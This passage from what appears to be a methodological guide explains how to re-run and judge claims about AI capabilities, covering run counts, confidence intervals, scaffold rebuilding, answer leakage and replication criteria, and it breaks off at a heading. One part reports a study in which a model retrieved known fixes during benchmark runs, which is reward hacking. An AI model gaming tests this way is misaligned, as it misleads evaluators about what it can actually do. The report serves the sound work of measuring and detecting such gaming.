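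Two runs can get the same score by solving different problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six of Epoch AI's 48 hard problems in the web app and six through the API. It solved eight different problems in all, so it solved only four both times (6 + 6 − 8 = 4). If someone had reported one of the six web-app successes at random, the chance that the API run also solved it would have been 4 in 6. Some of the mismatch may not be due to chance, because Epoch used a simple prompt in the web app instead of its scaffold.

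If every problem had the same 12.5% chance of being solved in each test, the two tests would have fewer than one solved problem in common on average. They shared four, which suggests that GPT-5 Pro can solve a few of the problems fairly reliably and others only occasionally. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even within a single task, runs that take different paths can get the same score, so steady scores don't necessarily show that the agent worked the same way each time.

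### How many runs to plan for

Suppose the model succeeds in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent. One run fails with probability 1 − p, so n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this has to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up. If the success rate is 8%, as it was for o3 in Heelan's smaller test, the tester needs 36 runs. If it is 1%, the tester needs 299. The probability of at least one success when the claim is true is the *sensitivity* of the re-run, and a tester who wants a sensitivity of 99% can replace 0.05 with 0.01.

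The true success rate, p, is unknown, and eight successes in 100 runs could easily come from a model with a rate of 5% or 12%. A 95% *confidence interval* gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result. The usual exact method sets the low end at the rate where eight or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the high end at the rate where eight or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 8 in 100, the interval is about 3.5% to 15%.

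A tester who plans for the low end needs 85 runs. If the true rate is 3.5%, 36 runs have a 28% chance of producing no successes, even though the claim is true.

| Original result | 95% interval for the rate | Runs needed at the observed rate | Runs needed at the low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 6.8% to 93% | 5 | 43 |
| 8 of 100 | 3.5% to 15% | 36 | 85 |
| 3 of 100 | 0.6% to 8.5% | 99 | about 480 |
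| 1 of 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 299 | about 12,000 |

Planning around the low end of the estimated range for the success rate is practical when the original had several successes, but it can require more runs than the tester can afford when there was only one. In that case, the tester can calculate the lowest success rate they are likely to detect within their budget and report it before starting. For example, 100 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one success only if the true rate is about 3% or more. Testing the stages separately may cost less if the claimant saved intermediate points.

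For an existence claim, the tester can stop at the first success, so the average number of runs is much lower than the maximum. With a true success rate of 8% and a limit of 85 runs, the average is between 12 and 13. But a tester who stops this way shouldn't estimate the rate as one divided by the number of runs. Success sometimes comes on the first or second run, giving an estimate of 100% or 50%, and these cases raise the average estimate to about 22%. A rate claim needs a number of runs chosen in advance. Testing whether the new rate agrees with the original is a separate matter.

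Comparing two models on a set of tasks calls for a different formula. If each model's score has a standard deviation of σ from one test to the next, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% threshold, the number of tests for each model is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / d².

In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, a typical standard deviation was 1.5 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of each model, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Many announced improvements are about this size and often rest on one run of each model.

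### When every run fails

If all n runs fail, the same calculation gives the highest success rate that the failures leave open. A rate p would produce n failures in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the limit is the rate at which this equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. The limit is therefore roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. With only a few runs, the shortcut gives a limit that is too high, so the exact formula is better.

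| Runs, all failures | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 8 | 38% | 31% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |

Three failures thus can't rule out that a model succeeds more often than it fails. The older models that failed all four of Epoch's attempts at the hypergraph problem could have a success rate of up to 53%. These figures are upper limits, not estimates. After eight failures, a rate above 31% would be hard to reconcile with the result, but most people would guess that the rate is much lower than that. Some statistical software reports a two-sided interval even when there are no successes, which gives higher limits of 71% after three failures and 37% after eight.

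A small risk can matter a great deal if many people use the model. If all 100 test runs fail, the true success rate could still be 3%, and at that rate 1,000 attempts would produce 30 successes on average. A developer arguing that a model can't do something dangerous therefore needs to say how many attempts a determined user could make, as well as how many the testers made.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

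Claimants naturally publish the run that worked. A model that succeeds in 8% of runs has an 81% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Readers who see only the successful transcript may expect the model to do it again, but the next run will fail 92% of the time. Publishing only that run misleads people about how hard the result will be to reproduce, even though the claim that the model can do the task is still true.

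A claimant's own success rate can be too high even if they share every transcript. Suppose 200 people each try an open problem once, and the model's true success rate is 0.5%. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds. That person can honestly report one success in one attempt, while the others have nothing to announce. A tester would need 598 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the result again. The claimant's rate is therefore likely to be too high for a famous problem that many people have probably tried.

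Researchers measure benchmark success as *pass@1*, the average success rate in a single attempt; *pass@k*, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts; or *pass^k*, the share solved in all k attempts. Fang and colleagues' 87% was a pass@5 figure. For DeepSWE-preview in the second of Bjarnason and colleagues' scaffolds, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. These three figures come from the same model in the same setup, so a tester has to know which measure the claimant used.

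It isn't necessary to make exactly k attempts. If a tester made m runs at a task and c succeeded, the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass@5 for that task is 78%. Averaging over the tasks gives the benchmark score. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated their figures this way from ten runs per task.

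Picking the best run also inflates scores with several levels. The highest of DeepSWE-preview's ten scores in the second scaffold was 37.0%, 2.6 points above their average. If a claimant published that score and a tester repeated the test once, the new score would probably be lower even though nothing had changed. In general, a new run has a 1 in 11 chance of beating the best of ten earlier runs under the same conditions, ignoring ties.

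On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business software, Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen's three runs varied much more. The paper concludes that Qwen's peak isn't reproducible. Three runs are too few to establish that, since a model that reaches its peak in a third of runs will miss it in both of the next two runs almost half the time. The variation does show that the best score alone is a poor summary.

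### When runs are not independent

The formulas above assume that each run is a fresh draw with the same chance of success. This assumption fails when nothing varies between runs. If a tester uses the same seed every time, makes the calculations independent of the batch, and uses tools that don't change, 100 runs will all be identical. The tester should give each run a different seed and record it, so that anyone can repeat a particular run.

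Runs can also influence one another. An agent may find files from an earlier run, or a chat website may carry over notes from a previous conversation. After one success, all the later runs may succeed only because of what was carried over. Each run therefore needs a clean copy of the environment with memory turned off, unless the claim is about a system that learns from its earlier attempts.

Shared conditions are harder to notice. If a tester makes all the runs in one afternoon, a server fault or a search engine outage can affect every one of them. Using a single prompt wording can also affect every run. If half of all reasonable wordings give a success rate of 16% and the other half give zero, the average is 8% and the formula gives 36 runs. But a tester who picks one wording and uses it 36 times has only a 50% chance of seeing a success, and more runs with that wording won't help. Splitting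 the 36 runs evenly between a good wording and a bad one raises the chance to 96%. When the claimant's exact prompt is missing, a tester should therefore spread the runs over several wordings, and over several days if possible.

Statisticians have a rough correction for runs that come in groups. If each group has m runs, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical results, then n runs carry about as much information as

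n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 runs in ten groups of ten and ρ = 0.1, the tester has the equivalent of about 53 independent runs. If all of them fail, the rule of three gives a limit of nearly 6% instead of 3%.

A tester re-running a claim about one task needs the success rate for that task. The benchmark average is a poor substitute, even if the claimant made only one attempt. DeepSWE-preview's pass@1, its average success rate on a single attempt, was 34.4%. If every task had that same chance of success, five attempts at each task would solve 88% of the tasks at least once. The actual figure was 52.9%, because the model solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

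## Rebuilding a scaffold that was not released

If the claimant has lost the scaffold or won't release it, the tester has to write a new one from whatever description exists. This needn't take much code, since Fang and colleagues' scaffold had only 91 lines, but every wrong guess about the original can lower the success rate.

### The parts of a scaffold

The transcripts of failed runs often show which part of a scaffold is missing or wrong.

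| Part | What it does | Failed runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Returns each tool result to the model and asks for the next step | The model describes a plan, and the run ends there |
| Tools | Let the model run commands, edit files or search | The model calls tools that don't exist, or gets one formatting error after another |
| Division of work | Splits the task among several prompts or copies of the model | Answers cover only some of the material and neglect some instructions |
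| Context | Selects the text the model receives at each step | The model repeats earlier work or misses an error message |
| Retries | Restart a step after an error, or allow another answer | One malformed command ends a promising run |
| Checking step | Tests an answer before accepting it | Confident answers fail a simple test |
| Limits | Stop the run after a set time or number of tokens | Many runs end in mid-task at about the same length |
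| Container and network | Supply software, memory and internet access | Installations fail, or programs die when memory runs out |

Small choices within one part of a scaffold can affect how well a model performs. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon Web Services built a simple scaffold and adapted it to models from seven developers. GPT models worked best when they could edit files with patches in a particular format. Grok 4.20 needed separate tools for viewing and editing, and did better without line numbers. When a command produced too much text, the scaffold cut the middle and kept the end, where test results usually appear. A tester who kept only the beginning of the output could hide a failed test from the model.

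When the security company SRLabs gave Gemma 4, a small open-weight model, all the work in one large prompt, the model returned incomplete results and stopped following the output instructions. With a more structured process, the same model found three real flaws that much larger models had missed.

The checking step is easy to overlook because an announcement may name only the model that made the discovery. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, recommends using one model to look for flaws and another to confirm them. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised benchmark of software repair tasks, three models had roughly twice the odds of success when they ran tests after their last edit. Some of that difference may be because runs that are already going well are more likely to reach testing.

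Running a second model in the rebuilt scaffold can help the tester tell a faulty scaffold from a weak model. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that each scaffold they studied had a typical way of failing, whichever model it ran. In the OpenCode scaffold, for instance, agents tended to idle until time ran out. If two unrelated models fail in the same way in the rebuilt scaffold, the tester should suspect the scaffold.

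### A procedure for rebuilding

1. Copy every detail from the claimant's description and any transcript, including tool names, the order of prompts, where long outputs stop and how the run ended.
2. List everything still unknown, with the plausible values of each item.
3. Build the simplest scaffold that fits the known details.
4. Confirm that it works on a task with a known result.
5. Run the target task. If every run fails, change one unknown at a time, starting with the likeliest cause.
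6. Save every version of the scaffold with the results of its runs.

The list of unknowns should be a working document. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes software that makes an agent treat each detail missing from a paper as a hypothesis to test and record. If a result still doesn't match, the agent must mark it as unmatched and give the reason.

A simple scaffold has fewer places for mistakes, and it is often good enough. Gupta and colleagues' scaffold matched or beat 61 of 66 published benchmark scores. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) also concludes that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools can perform nearly as well as a full framework.

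There are exceptions. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports one from a comparison of three scaffolds on general-assistant questions. On the harder questions, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 percentage points higher in a scaffold with explicit planning than in a simple loop. That figure excludes runs that crashed because of a software defect, and the gap is 14 points if crashes count as failures. The simple loop also had different tools, so planning may not explain the whole gap. On the easier questions, the model did at least as well in the simple loop. A planning step is therefore worth trying early when a simple loop gets nowhere on a long task.

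Step 4 needs two tests. In the first, the tester runs a known correct solution through the container and the scoring program, without using the model. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made this a routine check for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The audit found faults in 28 of them. Some had broken after release because a package or website had changed. After the repairs, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that models had solved every task, including several that no model had solved before.

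In the second test, the model attempts a task it is known to solve, because some faults appear only when an agent is running. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* lost 13 runs because two scaffolds gave the agent a different version of a program than the scorer used, and the scorer crashed after the agent rebuilt a component. *TerminalWorld* (2026) reports containers in which the agent's own software wouldn't install. If a model normally solves this task 90% of the time, it would fail twice in a row by chance only 1% of the time, so after two failures the tester should look for a fault before starting more runs.

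The tester should also record which tools the agent called, as *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) does, because agents often don't use the tools they are given.

If a run succeeds after a change of setting, the tester should repeat both versions before crediting the change. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold altered one model's score by up to four tasks out of 15, but another model's score changed by two tasks when the same setup was simply run again.

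### Dividing runs among unknown settings

Suppose a claimant's model found a flaw in 20% of runs, and the tester can afford 30 runs. With the right scaffold, 14 would give a 95% chance of at least one success. But the tester doesn't know whether the model opened the files itself or received all the code at once, or whether one agent did the work or several shared it. From the wording of the announcement, the tester puts the chance that the model opened the files itself at 80%, and the chance that there was only one agent at 70%. Treating these as independent gives four combinations:

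| How the model got the code | Agents | Probability | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened files itself | One | 56% | 13 |
| Opened files itself | Several | 24% | 9 |
| Received everything at once | One | 14% | 6 |
| Received everything at once | Several | 6% | 2 |

To divide the runs, the tester starts each combination with a weight equal to its probability and runs the one with the largest weight. After each failure, the tester multiplies that combination's weight by 0.8, the chance that a run fails even with the right settings. The first four runs therefore use the most likely combination, and the fifth uses the second most likely.

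If the claim is true and the model never succeeds with the wrong settings, this plan has an 86% chance of producing a success. Spending all 30 runs on the most likely combination gives only 56%. An even split gives 82%, so the tester's guesses don't need to be very accurate. A tester who changes only one setting at a time never tries the last combination, but loses less than a percentage point here. Raising the chance to 95% takes 49 runs, compared with 14 if the two missing facts were known.

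In practice, the wrong settings may only lower the success rate rather than reduce it to zero, which would improve the tester's chances. Time and token limits usually don't belong in such a table, because the tester can set them generously from the start.

### How far the scaffold changes the result

Semgrep, which sells software for finding security flaws, reports a large scaffold effect in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (25 August 2026). It tested models on four codebases with 144 confirmed insecure direct object references, flaws in which an application fails to check whether a user may access a particular record. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many of these flaws in its best scaffold as in its worst.

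One of the three scaffolds is Semgrep's own product. Semgrep acknowledged its interest and kept the product out of its main tables. Sol found 24.7% of the flaws with only the standard prompt, and the highest share found in any scaffold was 72.2%. If the 72.2% came from Sol in Semgrep's product, Sol's worst result was about 11%. Its results without the product would then still differ roughly 2.2-fold, which is enough to make a re-run fail.

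The comparison with Anthropic's Mythos, which found 13.9%, is much weaker. An AI judge scored Mythos's reports, while fixed matching rules scored the other models' reports, and the choice of rule mattered enough that Semgrep repeated its runs. Semgrep could use Mythos only inside Anthropic's Claude Security product, so it couldn't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. That product also looks for many kinds of flaws, while the test counted only one.

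Semgrep's scores also changed between its posts. In June, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM 5.2 an F1 score of 39%. F1 combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are correct. The August figure was 26.8%, on what Semgrep describes as its standard dataset. In a follow-up on 27 August, Semgrep (2026) reported that its product had found 63 flaws that Mythos missed, 40 of them in all three of its runs. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the comparison is between two complete products rather than two scaffolds around one model.

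Changing the scaffold usually makes a smaller difference on published benchmarks, though often a larger one than the gaps between leading models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects scores from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, while six leading models in the standard scaffold were only 4.9 points apart. Gupta and colleagues got 54.6% from Opus 4.5 with their simple scaffold, nearly matching its score in Claude Code.

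Vats and Golev found differences of only 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, most of them small enough to be due to chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40, so a run may exceed its budget before finishing a task that the scaffold can do. The scaffold's effect also depends on the model. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long tasks in several languages, Opus 4.8 scored between 69.8% and 92.3% across four scaffolds, while GLM-5.1's scores differed by less than one point.

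The choice of scaffold may matter less for a claim that a model can do a task at all than for a claim about how often it succeeds. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three scaffolds on AI research tasks. The best of three runs hardly depended on the scaffold, while the average of the three depended on it more.

### Time limits and hardware

Agents install software and run programs, so the machine they use can affect their results. Anthropic ran the same model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*). At the strictest level, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no cap on resources, 0.5% did, and the model's score was 6 points higher.

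Part of the problem was that Anthropic had used the benchmark's memory figures both as the amount the container software reserved and as the limit at which it killed the program, so a momentary spike could end a run. Allowing up to three times the specified resources removed most of the errors without clearly changing the score, since most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the agent could use methods that needed more memory. On another set of software repair tasks, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

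Averages like these can mislead someone testing a single task. When Gupta and colleagues removed both the time and memory limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0, they summarised the gain as 5 to 10 points, but the gains for individual models ranged from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that models solved reliably without the limits but repeatedly timed out on with them. If the claim concerns a task like that, a model that would almost always solve it can fail almost every time under the wrong limit.

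A time limit can also make a slow scaffold look like a bad one. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in the Terminus-2 scaffold than in OpenAI's Codex, but most of the gap disappeared when they allowed 32 times as much time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now allows eight hours for every task, and the strongest models rarely run out of time.

More time would not necessarily have saved a run that reached its limit. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one. The tester can check whether the limit caused the failures by giving a few of the runs that reached it much more time. If the claimant's success came within a stated budget, the tester should then repeat the test within that budget.

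### When the re-run is weaker than the original

A claimant may have spent weeks improving prompts and tools, while a tester spends an afternoon. This *unequal elicitation* can make a true claim look false. Starace notes that METR, which measures AI abilities, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less effort on the others. He also cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software tasks with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

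A published description of the setup may not reveal its weaknesses. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, could record whether researchers described their prompting strategy, but not whether the strategy was good.

Token budgets are easier to compare. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a team at the UK AI Security Institute gave six models far more tokens than usual. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average on 12 hard mathematics problems, with large differences between models. On software repair tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. A tester can plot the success rate against tokens used and keep raising the budget as long as the rate is still rising.

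The tester should refine the prompts and tools on similar tasks with known answers, and start on the target only when further changes stop helping. It also helps to show the claimant the rebuilt scaffold before the runs begin and ask what is missing. The report should give the hours and money each side spent and the number of versions each tried, so that readers can judge whether the effort was comparable.

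### When the re-run is easier than the original

After the announcement, the tester usually knows the answer and can unintentionally include it in the prompt. Choosing the right file, naming the kind of flaw, and stopping the model when it goes the wrong way all narrow the search. The amount of code the tester selects also matters, as Heelan's results showed. This is an issue in the April 2026 attempts to reproduce Mythos Preview's findings.

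The best safeguard is for someone who hasn't seen the answer to write the prompts and select the input, using only what the claimant knew before the discovery. A second person who knows the answer can score the output. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues used a similar separation in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) to reproduce results from 48 social-science papers. Their system extracted the methods from each paper, and the agents that rewrote the analysis never saw the paper, its code or its results.

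A tester's feedback can also give away the answer. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to difficult expert questions. This raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they weren't. A tester can give such feedback only if the claimant's model also had it, for example from a program that checks proposed solutions.

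The model may also look up the answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for the coding company Cursor, Jain examined 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Opus 4.8. An AI auditor found that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs, usually from the web and sometimes from later versions stored with the code. Jain then removed the code's history and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If all the lost successes were ones where the model had looked up the fix, it could still solve about three-quarters of the problems it had looked up without doing so.

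How often a model looks up the answer depends on the setup. Gupta and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 scored 6.9 points lower on SWE-bench Pro when they removed later versions of the code, even though it had no internet access in either test. Jain's restrictions lowered the same model's score by less than one point. A tester should therefore search the new transcripts for lookups, even if another team found few lookups by the same model.

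Blocking the network can't remove an answer the model learned in training. If no model that predates the announcement is available, the tester can rename functions and rearrange the code while leaving the flaw in place. A large fall in the success rate would suggest that the model had recognised the original. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* tested for this by changing code automatically and concluded that models were not merely recognising familiar snippets, although Semgrep was checking its own benchmark.

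Preventing leakage can make the re-run too weak. If the claimant's agent read manuals on the web, cutting off all web access removes a tool that may have been essential. The tester can supply copies of the manuals from before the announcement, or run the task both with and without web access and report the results separately.

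## Deciding whether the capability was reproduced

Unless the tester decides beforehand what would count as reproducing the result, the claimant and a critic can each pick the criterion that suits them. Suppose a claimant reports eight successes in 100 runs, and a tester who rebuilds the setup gets two in 100 runs of the same model. The claimant can correctly say that the model succeeded again, while a critic can correctly reply that it did so only a quarter as often.

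### Fixing the criterion before the first run

The choice of criterion can matter as much as the data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues repeated studies from 164 papers and judged the outcomes by 13 criteria. The share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion. Some of the spread arose because most of the criteria suited only some of the papers, but the highest figure came from pooling the new data with the original data, which already favoured the claim. In *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025) found 50 such measures in use or under discussion, each suited to a different question.

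Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which "any outcome would be considered diagnostic evidence" about the earlier claim, so a success has to raise confidence in the claim and a failure has to lower it. Many re-runs don't meet this definition. If a tester tries a weaker model in a guessed scaffold, a success would raise confidence in the claim, but a failure wouldn't lower it. Nosek and Errington call this a test of generalisability. It can be worth doing, but it would be a mistake to cite a failure as a failed replication.

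People who decide whether an attempt counts as a replication after seeing its outcome can dismiss an unwelcome failure, or treat a failure from a flawed attempt as decisive. A plan written beforehand makes this harder. It should specify the model and settings, the maximum number of runs, when to stop, who scores the output and by what rule, and the verdict for each possible outcome. It should also define an invalid run, such as one cut short by a server fault, because testers may be tempted to look for faults only in runs whose results they dislike. The tester can deposit the plan with a third party or publish its hash, and should ask the claimant to agree to it before the first run.

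After a re-run fails, the claimant may realise that an essential setting was never recorded and so was missing from the plan. Something similar happened to the physiologist Otto Loewi, who showed with frog hearts that a nerve releases a chemical that slows the heart. He and others then failed to repeat the experiment. Much later, the season turned out to matter, because Loewi had used winter frogs and the hearts of summer frogs respond far less to the chemical. A claimant can fairly explain a failure this way if they add the missing condition to the claim and somebody tests the new version. But if they add another condition after every failure, the claim will end up covering almost nothing.

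### Criteria for each kind of claim

One verified success is enough to reproduce an existence claim if it comes from the same model under the stated conditions, however many other runs failed. A success is verified once somebody has checked the output and read the transcript for hints and leaked answers. The plan also needs a maximum number of runs, calculated from the required sensitivity, after which the tester will stop and report a failure.

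Testing a claimed success rate means comparing it with the rate in new runs, with the number of runs fixed in advance and the claimant's own scoring rule. If answers can be partly right, the rule needs a scale, such as the security companies Semgrep and Vidoc used when they tried to reproduce findings of Claude Mythos Preview. Testing a claim that one model outperforms another requires new runs of both, because the lower-scoring model might have done as well in the same setup.

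Checking a claim that the model acted autonomously requires the original transcript, because a later success without help doesn't rule out that the model had help the first time. A report that makes several of these claims needs a separate criterion and verdict for each.

### Eight successes against two

In the hypothetical re-run, two verified successes are enough to show that the model can do the task. Whether the 8% rate has held up depends on how the tester compares the counts.

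The 95% confidence interval for the re-run's rate is about 0.2% to 7%. It excludes 8%, so the rate claim fails by this criterion. The original's interval, 3.5% to 15%, also excludes 2%. But both checks treat one of the two results as exact. *Evaluating Replications* (Simonsohn, 2016) criticised both checks, which had been used in a dispute over 100 repeated psychology studies. The team that had repeated the studies checked whether the original result fell inside the new interval. Published effects tend to be too large, so a big enough repeat will reject most true findings this way. The team's critics checked whether the new result fell inside the original interval, which is too lenient because about half of the false findings that had only just reached statistical significance would pass.

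A *prediction interval* allows for chance in both sets of runs. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, describe it as the range in which a repeat should fall if chance alone separates it from the original. They give formulas for averages, correlations and differences between groups. For a success rate p in n₁ original runs, followed by n₂ new ones, the corresponding 95% interval is

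p ± 1.96 √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

With p = 0.08 and 100 runs in each batch, the formula gives 0.08 ± 0.075, or about 0.5% to 15.5%. The re-run's 2% falls within this range, so chance could explain the drop. The formula is only approximate with so few successes, but an exact calculation agrees. If both batches had the same true success rate and ten successes between them, chance would split the ten at least as unevenly as eight and two about 10% of the time.

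Spence and Stanley checked their method by simulating 50,000 pairs of studies. The 95% prediction interval contained the repeat study's result in 95.2% of pairs, while an ordinary 95% confidence interval around the original result contained it in only 83% to 84% when the two studies were the same size. The tester can also calculate the prediction interval before starting, so the plan here could specify that any count from 1 to 15 successes would be consistent with the original.

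This criterion is too easy to meet when the original result is imprecise. Suppose the claimant had one success in 100 runs. The lower end of the prediction interval is below zero however many runs the tester makes, so even a re-run with no successes in a million attempts would count as consistent with the original. *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* (2016) reports a similar effect in psychology. The press had reported that only 36% of a set of studies replicated, yet 77% of the new results fell inside the 95% prediction interval. The paper warns that wide intervals can make a repeat "successful" without revealing much about whether the effect exists.

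A *replication Bayes factor* compares two people's predictions of a replication's result. Verhagen and Wagenmakers proposed it in *Bayesian tests to quantify the result of a replication attempt* (2014). The sceptic thinks there is no effect, while the proponent expects an effect like the original one, with the uncertainty that the original data leave. The factor is the probability the proponent gave the new result, divided by the probability the sceptic gave it.

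*Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating* (Ly, Etz and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of two experiments on whether great apes understand false beliefs. In the first experiment, 20 of 30 apes looked first at the place where a person would wrongly search for an object. In the second, 17 of 22 did. A proponent who had learned from the first experiment would have given the second result about 16 times the probability given by a sceptic who expected half the apes to look each way.

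A single verified success refutes a sceptic who claims that an AI model's success rate is exactly zero. A more interesting sceptical claim is that the true rate is 1% and the original 8 successes in 100 were luck. A proponent who starts with all rates equally likely and updates on the original result would give the re-run's 2 in 100 a probability of 2.1%. The sceptic would give it 18.5%, so the re-run favours the sceptic's claim by a factor of about nine.

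That factor measures only what the re-run added. The original result favoured the proponent by about 1,340 to 1, since a model with a 1% success rate would hardly ever succeed eight times in 100 runs. As Ly and colleagues show, the two factors multiply, so all 200 runs together still favour the proponent by about 150 to 1. However, the 1,340 relies on the claimant's count, and would be far too high if the claimant had run many batches and reported the best.

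The re-run is consistent with the original result by one criterion, contradicts it by a second, and shifts the odds towards a much lower success rate by a third criterion. Pooling both sets of runs gives a rate of 5%, with an interval of roughly 2.4% to 9%, though the true rate may be lower if the claimant was lucky. A hundred runs were too few to separate 8% from 2%. If the re-run had included 400 runs, the prediction interval would have started at about 2.1%, and eight successes, again a rate of 2%, would have fallen just outside it.

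### When a failure counts as a failure

Simonsohn's main complaint about the psychology dispute was that both sides classed every replication as a success or a failure. By his count, about 40 of the 100 replications succeeded, about 30 failed and about 30 were inconclusive. Judging a re-run of an AI capability also requires an "inconclusive" category.

Simonsohn's test in *Small telescopes* (2015) distinguishes a failure from an inconclusive result by checking whether the repeat can rule out every effect large enough for the original study to have detected. His earlier post, *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* (2013), explains that a repeat can find nothing statistically significant without having failed. A small repeat often can't rule out a large effect. According to *How best to quantify replication success?*, which compares such methods, the test first finds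 the effect that the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting, then checks whether the repeat's effect is significantly smaller than that.

The same two steps work for an existence claim based on 100 runs. If the true success rate were 0.4%, those runs would have had a 33% chance of at least one success. To rule out 0.4% at the usual 5% level, the tester needs about 750 failures in a row. In general, this kind of test takes about seven and a half times as many runs as the original. Simonsohn's rule of 2.5 times the original sample, which gives an 80% chance of an informative failure, was designed for ordinary experiments and doesn't carry over to counting rare successes.

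The test is expensive because it takes seven and a half times as many runs as the original search. For the thousand-run search that Carlini and colleagues described, that means about 7,500 runs, or nearly $150,000 at the same cost per run. Nobody can apply the test unless the claimant discloses how many runs the original search took.

### Bayes' rule for a failed re-run

Often the tester doesn't know the original setup, and a failure may mean only that the tester guessed it wrong. Bayes' rule makes the consequence explicit. Let π be the probability that the claim is true before the re-run, s the sensitivity of the re-run, and f the probability that the re-run reports a success even though the claim is false. After a failure, the probability that the claim is true is

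π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Suppose a reader gives the claim a 60% chance and f is 1%. With a sensitivity of 0.4, the numerator is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the denominator is 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.756, so a failure lowers the chance only to 48%. With a sensitivity of 0.95, the same failure lowers it to 7%.

| Sensitivity | How strongly a failure favours "the claim is false" | Probability after a failure | Probability after a success |
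|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.7 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 0.67 | 3 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 10 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 20 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

The ratio in the second column is (1 − f)/(1 − s). A tester should publish it so that readers who started with a different probability can update their own. Someone who gave the claim a 90% chance would still give it 31% after a failed attempt with a sensitivity of 0.95. Testers can also use the ratio to define an informative failure. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) gives 3 and 10 as the conventional cut-offs for substantial and strong evidence, so a failure becomes strong evidence against the claim at a sensitivity of about 0.9.

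More runs can't make up for not having the right setup. Suppose there is a 42% chance that the rebuilt scaffold is good enough, and the tester makes enough runs for a 95% chance of success if it is. The sensitivity is 0.42 × 0.95, or about 0.4. Unlimited further runs in the same scaffold would raise it only to 0.42, and the probability that the model has the capability, given a failure, would fall only from 0.48 to 0.47. Dividing the runs among plausible setups raises sensitivity much more. The 30-run plan for four possible scaffolds had a sensitivity of 86%, and a failure would reduce the probability to 0.18, compared with 0.40 if all 30 runs used the most likely scaffold.

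### Known positives and negative controls

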